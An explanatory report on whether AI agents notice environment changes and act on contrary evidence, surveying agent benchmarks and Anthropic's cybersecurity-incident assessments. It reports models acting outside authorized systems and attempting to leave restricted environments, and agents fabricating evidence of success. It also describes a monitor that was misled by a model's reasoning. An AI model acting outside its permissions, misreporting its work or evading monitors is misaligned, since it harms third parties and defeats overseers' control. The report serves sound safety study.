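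The same selection makes Tesla's nine crashes hard to interpret. If a detector gave a timely warning in 990 of 1,000 drives into blinding glare, and every warned driver took over, any crashes would come from the other ten. An investigator who examined those crashes would find that the detector had failed every time. The investigator would find the same if the detector had worked in only 500 drives, although there would probably be more crashes. Working out which case is closer to the truth requires data from the drives that didn't end in a crash.

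Regulators also depend heavily on the companies' own reports. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over them. Tesla apparently had difficulty finding the relevant crashes in its own data. In the July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow it to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole. A rate for glare or fog would also require the number of miles driven in those conditions, which a detector that misses glare or fog would undercount.

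## Do language-model agents notice when their environment changes?

A language-model agent usually has no physical sensors, but like a self-driving car, it has only a partial view of its environment. It may receive a copy of a web page from the moment the page loaded, or a tool reply that omits some of the relevant facts. It works from its context, the text available to the model at each step, which includes its instructions and whatever earlier replies still fit. This text doesn't update when the environment changes, so a price the agent read forty steps ago looks the same as one it has just read.

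Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, traced 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models to the first step that went wrong. In tasks with medical records, at least nine in ten failures occurred because the agents didn't find all the information they needed. Often, a tool returned only part of a patient's record by default, and the agents treated it as the whole record. In file-handling tasks, agents lost track of which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong one. This accounted for 23% of GPT-4.1's failures there and 10% of o3's. When the researchers changed the medical tool to show how many records existed and how many it had returned, GPT-4.1's failures to find information fell from ten in thirty tasks to none, although four runs then exceeded their limits on text or steps.

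An agent can therefore be wrong about an environment that isn't changing, and many benchmarks test only that case. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes a group of these benchmarks where the environment changes only when the agent calls a tool.

### Values that go out of date

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which a value changes after the agent has read it. In one, the agent uses a mailbox, a calendar and a booking portal to arrange a clinic appointment. The portal shows where a session will take place. Once the agent starts filling in the booking form, the software moves the session without announcing it. The agent could have discovered the change by reopening the page that shows the location. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, failed all 16 attempts.

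In another task, the agent must approve an insurance claim for the claimed amount minus the deductible, or for the policy's limit if that is lower. The limit changes after the agent has read it. Suppose someone claims $900 with a $100 deductible, and the limit falls from $1,000 to $600. An agent that relies on its earlier reading approves $800 instead of $600. Opus 5 checked the policy again without prompting and succeeded in all 10 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10.

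The samples are small, but chance can't explain the gap between Opus 5's two results. No successes in 16 attempts is hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 17%, and ten in ten is hard to reconcile with one below about 74%. The tasks differ in too many ways to establish the cause. Calculating an amount may give the model a reason to look up the limit again, whereas it may treat a location as settled after reading it once. Both changes were detectable, unlike the open door in the cold store, because the evidence was a page away. The agent had to look again to find it, and whether it did depended on the task.

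### Missed changes among failed runs

Wang and colleagues roughly estimated how often such problems cause failures in more ordinary tasks. For their benchmark, HORIZON, they collected 3,132 trajectories from web browsing, shell commands, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms, of which 1,995 failed. The category for undetected environment change includes the renamed database columns and the ignored "permission denied" error. It also includes a web task in which a page loads slowly behind a pop-up, and the agent proceeds as if it had reached Mark Johnson's profile while the screen still shows another user's. In a robot task, the gripper randomly drops a block and the agent continues without checking where the block is.

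The category accounted for 11.3% of failed web runs and 17.3% of failed shell runs. Planning errors dominated the database and robot failures. The study gives no overall share for the category, but its figures imply about 14% or 15% of all failures.

That overstates how often agents missed a change, because the category also covers disturbances that would have spoiled the run even if the agent had detected them, such as an unstable server. In one of the paper's failed shell runs, the agent writes a file, then asks for a directory listing and the name of the current folder, and gets nothing back. It then tries a command that should print the word "test", and again gets nothing. The shell is probably broken, and trying that command was a sensible way to find out.

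The estimate also depends heavily on the model. The category made up 32.5% of Claude 4 Sonnet's failures, but the published figures imply only 1% or 2% for GPT-5-mini. This may be partly because the researchers built the web and shell tasks by lengthening ones that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly. That would screen out environments that confused GPT-5-mini but not those that confused Claude, so the gap is poor evidence that one model notices changes better than the other. (One chart's caption names older versions of both models, so even their identity is slightly uncertain.)

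A language model assigned the categories. On a trial set of 40 failed runs, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, which suggests that the boundaries between categories are unclear.

### Wrong values without an error message

Kraishan caused the faults himself, so he knew what went wrong and when. Sorting failures after the fact leaves doubt about both. His 1,920 trials used 24 multi-step tasks, including share trading and vehicle control. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong once. The tool timed out, became unavailable, rejected a parameter name as if someone had changed it, or returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a list with an item missing. A separate language model, not told whether there had been a fault, then read the call, the reply and what the agent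 wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem.

| What the tool did | Agent treated the reply as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timed out | 91.6% |
| Became unavailable | 91.2% |
| Rejected a parameter name | 91.2% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Worked normally | 26.8% |

The models noticed the three explicit errors almost equally often, even though an agent has to respond to each one differently, by trying again, finding another tool or rewriting the call. This suggests that the models were mainly responding to the error message itself.

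To notice a wrong value, a model has to compare it with something else. In Kraishan's example, a fuel level is higher than the tank can hold. But if an agent looks up a share price for the first time and the reply is 20% too high, its context may contain nothing that suggests the price is wrong, and then no model could reliably detect the error. Some of the 41% of wrong values that the agents missed were probably of this kind, so even a perfect agent might have scored below 100%.

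The evidence that reasoning models detect faults less often comes from three pairs of models. The gap was 16.6 percentage points for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.0 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's gap could easily be chance, and Claude's was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan analyzed all of its faulty trials instead of matched pairs. The scoring may also have disadvantaged reasoning models, because an agent that registered the fault but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it, even if it then changed its plan. The judging model's scores matched a human's on 86% of the trials that both scored.

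The wrong values had little apparent effect on the final state of the simulated environment. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. However, the fault changed only the tool's reply and left the underlying records correct. If an agent read a wrong account balance and reported it to the user, it would mislead the user without altering the account, so a test of the final state would not detect the error.

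*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) examined this sort of harm directly in 30 tasks with a real file system, a database and a local web server. Correct recovery ranged from 19% to 68%, and in 6% to 26% of runs with a fault, the agent confidently reported a specific result it had never obtained. The failures began when the agent first accepted the bad data, before it had retried anything or drifted from its goal. As in Kraishan's trials, the type of fault mattered more than the model.

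Software that checks replies before they reach the agent has a similar weakness. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested an automatic checker on faults copied from production incidents. The checker caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 faults inside plausible text. Wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed the task's test.

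A changed environment can cause silent tool errors. *RITE* (2026), which tests shopping agents, counts stale data as one such error, alongside shifted numbers and products confused with near-duplicates. If a tool returns yesterday's stock count, the agent receives a well-formed but wrong number, and it can't easily tell whether the tool is faulty or the environment has changed.

### Telling the agent to check

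Telling an agent to check its results did not clearly improve detection in one test. Kraishan added a line to the instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning, asking it to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. Detection rose by 2.5 points with reasoning and 0.6 without, both well within chance. Detection of wrong values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only one instruction and one family of models, so other wordings or models might do better.

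A short warning did help in an earlier experiment. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models simple sums along with the output of a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, it might show 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it, and their accuracy fell far below what they achieved without a calculator. The researchers then added a warning that "the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the models to verify the output. When the models also had to reason step by step, their accuracy changed as follows:

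| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

These models are long out of date, and the two that were already accurate gained little. The difference in task probably matters more. A model can check a calculator by doing the sum itself, but an agent halfway through a booking may have no second way to obtain a flight price. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may also become less effective when the model is also carrying out a plan. The wording differed too. Sun and colleagues told their models that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan only asked the models to compare results with expectations. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time.

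A reminder also did little in the clinic task. When Kadu and colleagues reminded Opus 5 to check the session and gave it a link to the page, it succeeded in 2 of 16 attempts. When they also showed it the current location, it succeeded in 15. The model could use the new information, so the difficulty was getting it to look for it.

### Hidden rules that change

In all these tests, the change or fault affects one value or one tool. An agent may also have to notice that a rule it has learned no longer holds, which resembles a concept shift. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this in 256 episodes.

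In one episode, the agent manages a factory's work orders. For each order it sees eight numbers and chooses one of four actions: keep the current sequence, change the sequence, authorize overtime or move the order to another production line. Only three of the numbers matter at a time. At first, a stronger intervention is better when an order needs more labor, when the line's output is falling and when a broken machine will take longer to recover. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. The machine's recovery time stops mattering and a forecast of its downtime starts to matter. A stronger intervention is also now better when output is rising instead of falling.

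The agent handles 12 batches of eight orders and learns how much each choice earned. Before each batch, it can test up to 16 made-up orders and see what all four actions would earn. The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. The software deletes past orders and choices from the agent's context but leaves their scores and the agent's test results. The agent can therefore discover the change by seeing its scores fall or by repeating an old test and getting a different result.

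The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for choices nearly as good as the best one. It averages zero for random choices and 100% for perfect ones. For one order after the change, the four actions were worth 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. Scored on that order alone, the best choice would get 100%, keeping the current sequence 28%, and moving the order −66%. GPT-6 Sol moved the order. The line's output was falling steeply, which would have called for a strong intervention under the old rule.

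The researchers measure what the agent has learned by asking it which numbers matter, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. Each time the environment changes, one number stops mattering, another starts to matter and a third reverses its effect. The change-recognition score penalizes both missing any of these three changes and inventing others. In the factory episode, GPT-6 Sol identified the number that stopped mattering and the one that started to, but missed the reversal and scored 80%. It had run a pair of tests that differed only in the output trend, so this is an example of an agent continuing despite contrary evidence.

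| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Same answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 64% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 48% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38% | 26% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 10% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12% | 14% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 6% | 33% |

The last column shows the share of episodes in which the agent gave identical assessments before and after the change. Across all models, this happened in 36.3% of the episodes with both assessments. The share is an imperfect measure of failing to notice, because a different answer can be just another wrong guess. Llama gave different answers two thirds of the time but almost never the right ones. An identical answer is better evidence of a missed change for the stronger models, which usually had a fairly good idea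 of the original rule.

Reversals were the hardest part to recognize, partly because an agent received credit only if it got the direction right both before and after the change. The agents identified 33.5% of the numbers that had started or stopped mattering, but only 10.8% of the reversals.

Six of the models did clearly better than chance before the change. Their calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch after it, and over the last two batches each was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. The effect looks much smaller across all batches, where removing the change raised calibrated accuracy by an average of 6.2 points for the six models in the main comparison, or 5.3 for all seven tested without the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash was not tested without it. These averages are low because they include the batches before the change and the weak models, whose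 accuracy had little room to fall.

GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.6 points higher when the rule stayed fixed, but it also ran far fewer tests, 57 per episode instead of 99. Much of the change's effect on that model was probably extra testing.

When Wang, Lai and colleagues made the agents run more tests by requiring them before every batch, average accuracy fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. Leaving past orders and their results in the context raised accuracy by 9.4 points on average in the main comparison. The models therefore seem to be better at using evidence than at choosing which evidence to collect. Qwen3.8 27B was the exception to this gain, and its accuracy fell by about 4 points. With the extra history, it almost stopped repeating its old tests, and it may have relied on results from before the change.

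The benchmark's rules are artificial, and each change follows the same pattern. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic changes with agents that work through a command line. They identified what the agent had assumed about its environment in each successful run, such as where a resource was, then changed the environment so that the assumption was false but the task was still solvable. The agents did substantially worse, and often encountered evidence of the change without working out its cause.

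### Which models the results cover

The eight models in AdaExploreBench include recent ones, but not Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of late 2026. Kraishan's six are considerably older or smaller. Change recognition in AdaExploreBench ranged from 6% to 64%, and the models that made the best decisions also recognized changes best, so the newest models may well notice more than the tested models did. But overall ability only weakly predicts performance on a particular task. Opus 5 caught every changed insurance limit, but without help it never booked the clinic appointment correctly.

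## Why do agents carry on when the evidence says they are wrong?

An agent can persist in an error because it has no evidence of it, doesn't look for evidence, or doesn't use the evidence it has. The cold store's controller had no evidence, the agent booking the clinic appointment could have found some by reopening a page, and GPT-6 Sol already had some in its own test results when it missed the reversed rule. A better sensor would help the controller and a habit of checking would help the booking agent, but neither would help an agent much if it already has the evidence.

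*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Two observations in its record showed the mistake, but it didn't respond to either.

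### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

To measure how common this is, Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six systems, each made up of several language-model agents. In each run they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure. Where they could measure its timing, the median was 18% of the way through the run.

In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. Together, these 60 runs make up 88% of the 68. In one run, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

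Noticing a problem didn't lead to a full repair either. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents retried, replanned or otherwise responded in 34. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, such as a false belief or a bad plan, and only four removed part of it. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent got stuck again in a slightly different way.

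The 88% probably overstates how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs, and an agent that used the evidence in time might well have succeeded. Some of the failed agents may also have lost their chance to respond. In 55% of the runs of one system, Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software printed an answer that no agent had written.

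Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. It had the information that each run had failed, which makes contrary evidence easier to find, and the study doesn't report how often human annotators would agree with it. An older dataset has human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. In 59% of these, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label. The two labels don't have to match, because an error can enter before the step that makes it decisive.

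Claude also judged which controls would have detected each error and been able to act on it:

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
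| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |

Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody has rerun the agents with any of these controls, so the table shows where a control could have helped, not how many failures it would have prevented. The independent judge may be the most overrated control, because it can also ignore what it reads, as the agent checking the gyms did.

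### How long an error stays hidden

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and compared them with 610 successful ones. The agents used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and human annotators then read the runs and decided every label. They marked three points in each failed run:

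| Point in the failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the decisive error | 7 |
| The error becomes unrecoverable | about 12 |
| The first visible sign of the error appears | about 16 |
| The run ends | 27 |

"Unrecoverable" means only that the annotators saw no successful correction after that point. The median gap between an error and the point where it became unrecoverable was one step. The medians in the table are five steps apart, but the difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference. About 39% of the errors left no step for recovery, while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

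In one run, an agent tried at step 2 to move into a code repository's folder. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was. A successful move also prints nothing, so the agent assumed the move had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. It had little evidence of its mistake until the first error message at step 23, although displaying the current folder would have revealed it.

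The most common decisive error was acting on an unverified assumption, which occurred in 31% of failed runs. Agents continued despite evidence against an assumption in only 4%. Forgotten requirements, misread outputs and premature actions accounted for another 23%, and most of the remaining errors came from a lack of knowledge or skill.

Unused evidence seems to matter more after the error. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals at about the same rate, 74% and 72%. But 92% of successful runs responded to at least one signal, while 37% of failed runs did so before they became unrecoverable. The last two percentages apparently cover only the runs that received a signal. Part of this gap follows from the definitions. A successful run can respond at any point before it ends, while a failed run typically has one step after its decisive error, and the first visible sign usually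 comes later than that. So the comparison doesn't show how many failures a better response would have prevented.

Most agents kept working after recovery had become unlikely, and only 18% of failed runs ended soon afterwards. In 24% of failed runs, the agent recognized that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually after the error had become unrecoverable.

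Zhao and colleagues tested whether a second model could catch these failures as they happened. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read a run up to a given step and judged whether it was already unrecoverable. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of unrecoverable runs when given just the task's name. Adding the task's main requirements raised the share it caught to 29%. Many errors look like sensible work unless the monitor has been told what the agent was supposed to produce.

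### Agents told they were offline

A false briefing can make it hard to tell whether an agent ignored evidence or had good reason to discount it. Anthropic encountered this problem when its models acted on real organizations' systems during security exercises. It described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) and reassessed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

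In each exercise, a model had to find a piece of data hidden in a fictional company's network. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The instructions didn't list which systems were part of the exercise. The three models that Anthropic examined in depth interpreted their surroundings differently.

Claude Mythos 5 concluded that it was using a simulated internet. At one point it wrote that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It then considered that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real, but decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's first account, the model's reasons included a 2026 date, which was correct but which it took as a sign of staging. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. When real systems later reacted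 to what it had done, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, tested whether it was on the real internet and got mixed results. Some security certificates were genuine, for example, but some replies seemed too fast. The model decided that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. Much later it recognized a real company's name, concluded that the company was outside the exercise, and stopped.

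Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the model could reach the company's website and the name nearly matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic interrupted copies of the run to ask, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. Its main mistake was believing it had permission, so more evidence that the company was real could not have corrected it.

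### The same outputs without the context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, in isolation, to separate instances of the model. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly described only three outputs (about 1%) that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

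The research model showed a smaller gap. Separate instances judged that 66% of the evidence from its testing period pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run.

These gaps reflect more than bias. The separate instances hadn't seen the earlier context, including the briefing, so they had less reason to expect a simulation. The researchers also asked them directly whether each output looked real, which nobody asked the original Mythos 5 during its run. The test still shows that Mythos 5 could recognize much of the evidence as realistic, which rules out simple inability as the explanation.

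Mythos 5 gave different answers to questions inserted at different points in the run. Soon after committing to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when Mythos 5 carried out the plan around action 1,400. It then rose to between 30% and 40% near the end, after the software had condensed the earlier part of the run to save space. Because the evidence was accumulating, an unbiased reader should have become more willing to acknowledge real effects.

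### Changing the evidence

Anthropic also restarted the models from saved points, edited the evidence in front of them and recorded what they did next:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the systems were real | Stated that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Abandoned its original route in every rerun |
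| Research model | No change, restarted where it had recognized the company | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the situation was real | Stopped in every rerun |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Engaged the target in 67% of reruns instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Engaged the target in 23% of reruns, almost always only to read |
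| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Stopped in every rerun |

The 88% comes from reruns that began just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The models responded much more reliably to direct statements than to evidence they had to draw a conclusion from.

The research model's decision to stop looks partly lucky. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. But if the same reasoning kept it going every time, it could continue much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

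Even a clear instruction lost much of its effect after a few turns. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in 40% if three turns of its own activity followed. This may help explain why a general instruction to check tool results did so little in Kraishan's test.

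### Misperception, bias or indifference

Anthropic at first favored honest misperception as the explanation. The models had been told that they were offline, security exercises often include realistic details, and the models kept describing a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September it withdrew that judgment. Anthropic now thinks its claims about the models' beliefs relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and it describes their behavior as biased and reckless.

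Honest misperception still explains part of what happened. Many of the models' training tasks take place in simulations, so when unsure, they may lean toward believing they are in one. The briefing also justified starting with a strong belief that this was a simulation. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and each output it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent outputs would bring the odds to about even. But by the two-worlds argument, realistic detail could never rule out a perfect replica of the internet. That could excuse a model for being unsure whether its surroundings are real, but if it can't rule out real victims, it has a good reason not to take a harmful step.

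Biased reasoning explains more of the pattern, especially why Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm less often after it had chosen a plan. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that operators wouldn't read them and in 13% otherwise, although who read the answers had no bearing on whether the systems were real. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% at most.

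The best evidence for indifference is that the additional signs of reality changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not how often it acted. In one rerun it wrote that the system looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". But complete indifference doesn't fit its response to the plain statement. In those reruns it never used its original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan instead. Mythos 5 seems to have weighed the possibility of real harm only when the evidence left almost no doubt, which is far too high a threshold for a harmful action.

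Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity showed signs of unspoken doubt in some places where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

The lack of an easy way to give up probably contributed. Researchers reran the task after giving the research model a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty. In every rerun, the model used the command within four turns of finding that its assigned target was gone. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but another configuration error prevented it from ending the task, and it went on to act on an outside system.

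### The monitor that believed the model

Reasoning that misleads a model can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that reviews transcripts after the fact for sabotage and unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

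Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution, though. The same monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning, and didn't flag it when shown only the actions and results. A monitor may therefore need to judge the actions before reading the model's explanation of them. A later section covers other ways to give monitors independent information. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, reliably caught the behavior in all three incidents.

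### Newer models

Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

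Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than the two older Opus models. The improvement was clearer in a separate test of how often models tried to leave a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 56%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

Biased reasoning alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse. On a separate ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Mythos 5 was probably more willing to take a harmful action once it had an excuse for one.

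Mythos 5's training may be part of the reason. Anthropic had tried tasks that teach models to respect limits, including some deliberately impossible ones where the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It left these tasks out of training for the released version, which its employees found more usable, and now considers that a mistake. An intermediate version trained on a wider set of such tasks had an average biased-reasoning score of about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

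The rates in the simulated exercise may not carry over to real systems. In every harmful run, the model correctly described its surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates. A model might behave better on a real system, or it might make the same excuse there and be wrong.

The opposite concern is that newer models behave well because they recognize a test. This concern arose after another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models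 did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

According to the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's published record of their testing, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still sometimes reason in a biased way, though much less often than older models. Anthropic has given METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation of the incidents. The agreement initially covers eight weeks and can be extended, and METR has apparently not published any findings from the investigation yet. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it doesn't independently check what happened in the incidents.

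## Can a deployed model's accuracy be watched without the right answers?

An agent booking an appointment can check its work by reopening a page, but a predictive model's owner usually has to wait for the outcome. A hospital that predicts 14-day survival finds out after two weeks whether the patient survived. A lender finds out after months whether a borrower repaid, and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have. Until then, the owner has only inputs, predictions and confidence scores. No method can estimate accuracy from these reliably under every kind of shift, so every monitor that relies on them depends on an assumption about how the world changes.

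### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose the cold store's owner installs a gas sensor to sort good crates from spoiled ones. Good crates give readings around 10 and spoiled ones around 20, both with a standard deviation of 5, and the two kinds are equally common. The correct probability that a crate with reading x is spoiled is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4(x − 15)))

This gives 50% at a reading of 15 and 88% at 20. Then a cleaner spills solvent near the sensor, and a good crate gives a reading of 60. The formula gives a chance of about 1 in 66 million that the crate is good. The result depends only on how far the reading is from the boundary at 15, so confidence keeps rising even where the training data contained nothing similar. Neural networks usually turn their final scores into probabilities with this formula or a version of it for many classes, and they can make the same mistake.

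A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is always 95% confident but right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.25.

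Good calibration on last year's data doesn't guarantee good calibration on this year's. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 pretrained image models on satellite and aerial pictures (the 2025 study of vision and language models with the same title is a different paper). On two of the datasets, average calibration error was about 0.02 for clean images. Under heavy simulated cloud, it rose to 0.25 for general-purpose models and 0.44 for models pretrained on images of the Earth. At the heaviest cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule for withholding low-confidence answers withheld almost none.

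The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant fitted on labelled data. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models could counteract the damage from these shifts. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Changing how models are trained may work better. The training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of image corruption tested.

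Missing evidence can also leave a model's median confidence unchanged, even when individual confidence scores respond to the loss. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, 300 questions about videos. When he cut the number of frames from about 18 to 6, the model's median stated confidence stayed at 90%, but fewer answers passed the same confidence threshold. The share that passed fell from 64% to 54%, which was enough to keep the error rate among those answers at about 9%.

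### Comparing new inputs with old ones

An input-change test compares each new batch of inputs with a stored sample of old ones. The simplest kind examines one input variable at a time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions and raises an alarm if a gap that large is unlikely to occur by chance. Another kind trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier does better than guessing.

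Both tests would quickly detect the solvent, but they would also raise an alarm if a new supplier's crates gave readings around 5 and 25 instead of 10 and 20. The sorter's accuracy would then rise from 84% to 98%, because fewer crates would fall near the boundary. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) call such shifts benign and argue that an alarm should depend on whether the model's errors have become more frequent or serious.

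*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that ignores one of its three inputs. If that input changes, a test that checks the inputs raises an alarm although every prediction stays the same. The paper also gives an example of a change that testing each input separately misses. The correlation between two inputs rose from 0 to 0.2, while their individual distributions stayed the same. With 50,000 samples from before and after, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected no significant change in either input (p = 0.33 and 0.60). Comparing how much each input contributed to the model's predictions showed a clear difference. This difference was still not evidence of lost accuracy, because the rule linking the inputs to the right answer had not changed.

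Testing inputs separately also multiplies false alarms. If a hospital model has 900 inputs and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, every check of unchanged data will produce 45 false alarms on average.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

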